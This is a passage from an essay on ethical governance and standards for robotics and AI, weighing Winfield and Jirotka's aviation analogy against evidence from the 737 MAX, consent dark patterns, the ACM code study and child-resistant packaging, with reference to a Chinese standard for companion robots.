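In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems*, Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2018) argue for regulating the makers of these systems. They define ethical governance as the processes, culture and values that lead an organisation to behave well. They ask organisations to publish a code of conduct, train everyone in ethics, and assess the ethical risks of each new product with help from people outside the company. They also want organisations to be open about how they do this and to value ethical governance for its own sake.

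Winfield and Jirotka compare robots with airliners. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, but they know that the industry has strict safety certification and that investigators examine accidents and publish their findings. In Winfield and Jirotka's scheme, ethical principles lead to standards, which regulators can then make compulsory. The public would trust robots because it could see that somebody checks the makers and acts when things go wrong. This fits well with Nickel's view that makers should give users good reasons for trust.

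The comparison is persuasive about what would justify trust but weaker evidence about what produces it. Airliners also have an excellent safety record, and passengers may be responding to that or to years of uneventful flights. Winfield has a stake in the argument, since he helped write BS 8611 and chaired the group behind IEEE 7001. To separate the effects of governance and performance on trust, researchers would need to show people equally reliable robots from makers with different kinds of oversight.

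Aviation also shows how governance can fail. Boeing's 737 MAX had passed certification before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The certificate alone had been a poor reason for trust, because the US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing and the people doing it weren't independent enough. After the crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, while public inquiries examined both the company and its regulator. A defender of Winfield and Jirotka can fairly cite the grounding as an example of governance working.

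### When compliance takes the place of ethics

Critics of ethical standards worry that a company will meet the standard and then stop thinking about ethics. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh expressed a form of this worry when they complained that ethicists had served as a fig leaf for European policy. A standard could be worse than none if it gave a company a certificate to show to the people it had wronged.

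Online consent shows how this could happen. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the pop-ups that ask visitors to popular British websites to accept tracking. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers derived from European law. In an experiment, removing the option to refuse from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The low compliance rate mostly shows weak enforcement. The experiment is more troubling for China's rule on intimate contact, because it shows that recorded consent can depend on where a designer puts a button. A care robot that asks "Ready for your wash?" and displays a large "yes" would get confirmation from many people who would rather wait.

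Defenders of standards can reply that an unwritten ideal is even easier to evade. A written rule lets a customer, a competitor or a court prove that a robot failed to disclose what it is. A mandatory rule also protects careful companies from rivals that would otherwise gain by encouraging dependence. Winfield and Jirotka anticipate the objection and insist that ethical governance must be a core value and not a smokescreen, though auditors cannot easily test what a company values.

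The reply works better for minimum requirements that a tester can check, such as disclosure and deletion, than for process standards. A company can follow a process standard by consulting people and recording what they said, then build what it had already planned. Auditors could reduce this problem by asking what the consultation changed. If a company has never altered or cancelled a product after an ethical assessment, its assessments are probably a formality.

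### Whether standards change products

Nobody can yet know what effect China's standard will have, and there is little direct evidence for the older ones. In *RoboTED*, Winfield and Katie Winkle (2020) assessed the ethical risks of a smart teddy bear and found that considering them led to changes in the design. But the bear was hypothetical, so the changes cost nothing and no manager had to approve them.

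Codes of conduct seem to have little effect by themselves. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers short scenarios involving ethical decisions. Some participants saw the ACM's code first, and the researchers found no significant difference between their decisions and the others'. This counts against relying on a published code, but the study didn't test the training, assessments and openness that Winfield and Jirotka also want.

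Mandatory rules with a clear test have a better record, at least in safety. Gregory Rodgers (1996), in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, estimated that the American packaging rules had cut deaths from these medicines among children under five by 45%. The rules changed the product itself, and regulators could count the deaths. China's requirements for disclosure, deletion and a fixed identifier also change the product. To tell whether a rule reduces emotional dependence, however, regulators would first have to agree on what to count.

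Chinese companies also sell robots abroad. If the standard takes effect, researchers could compare owners of the same model inside and outside China to see whether those in China use it differently or find it easier to give up.
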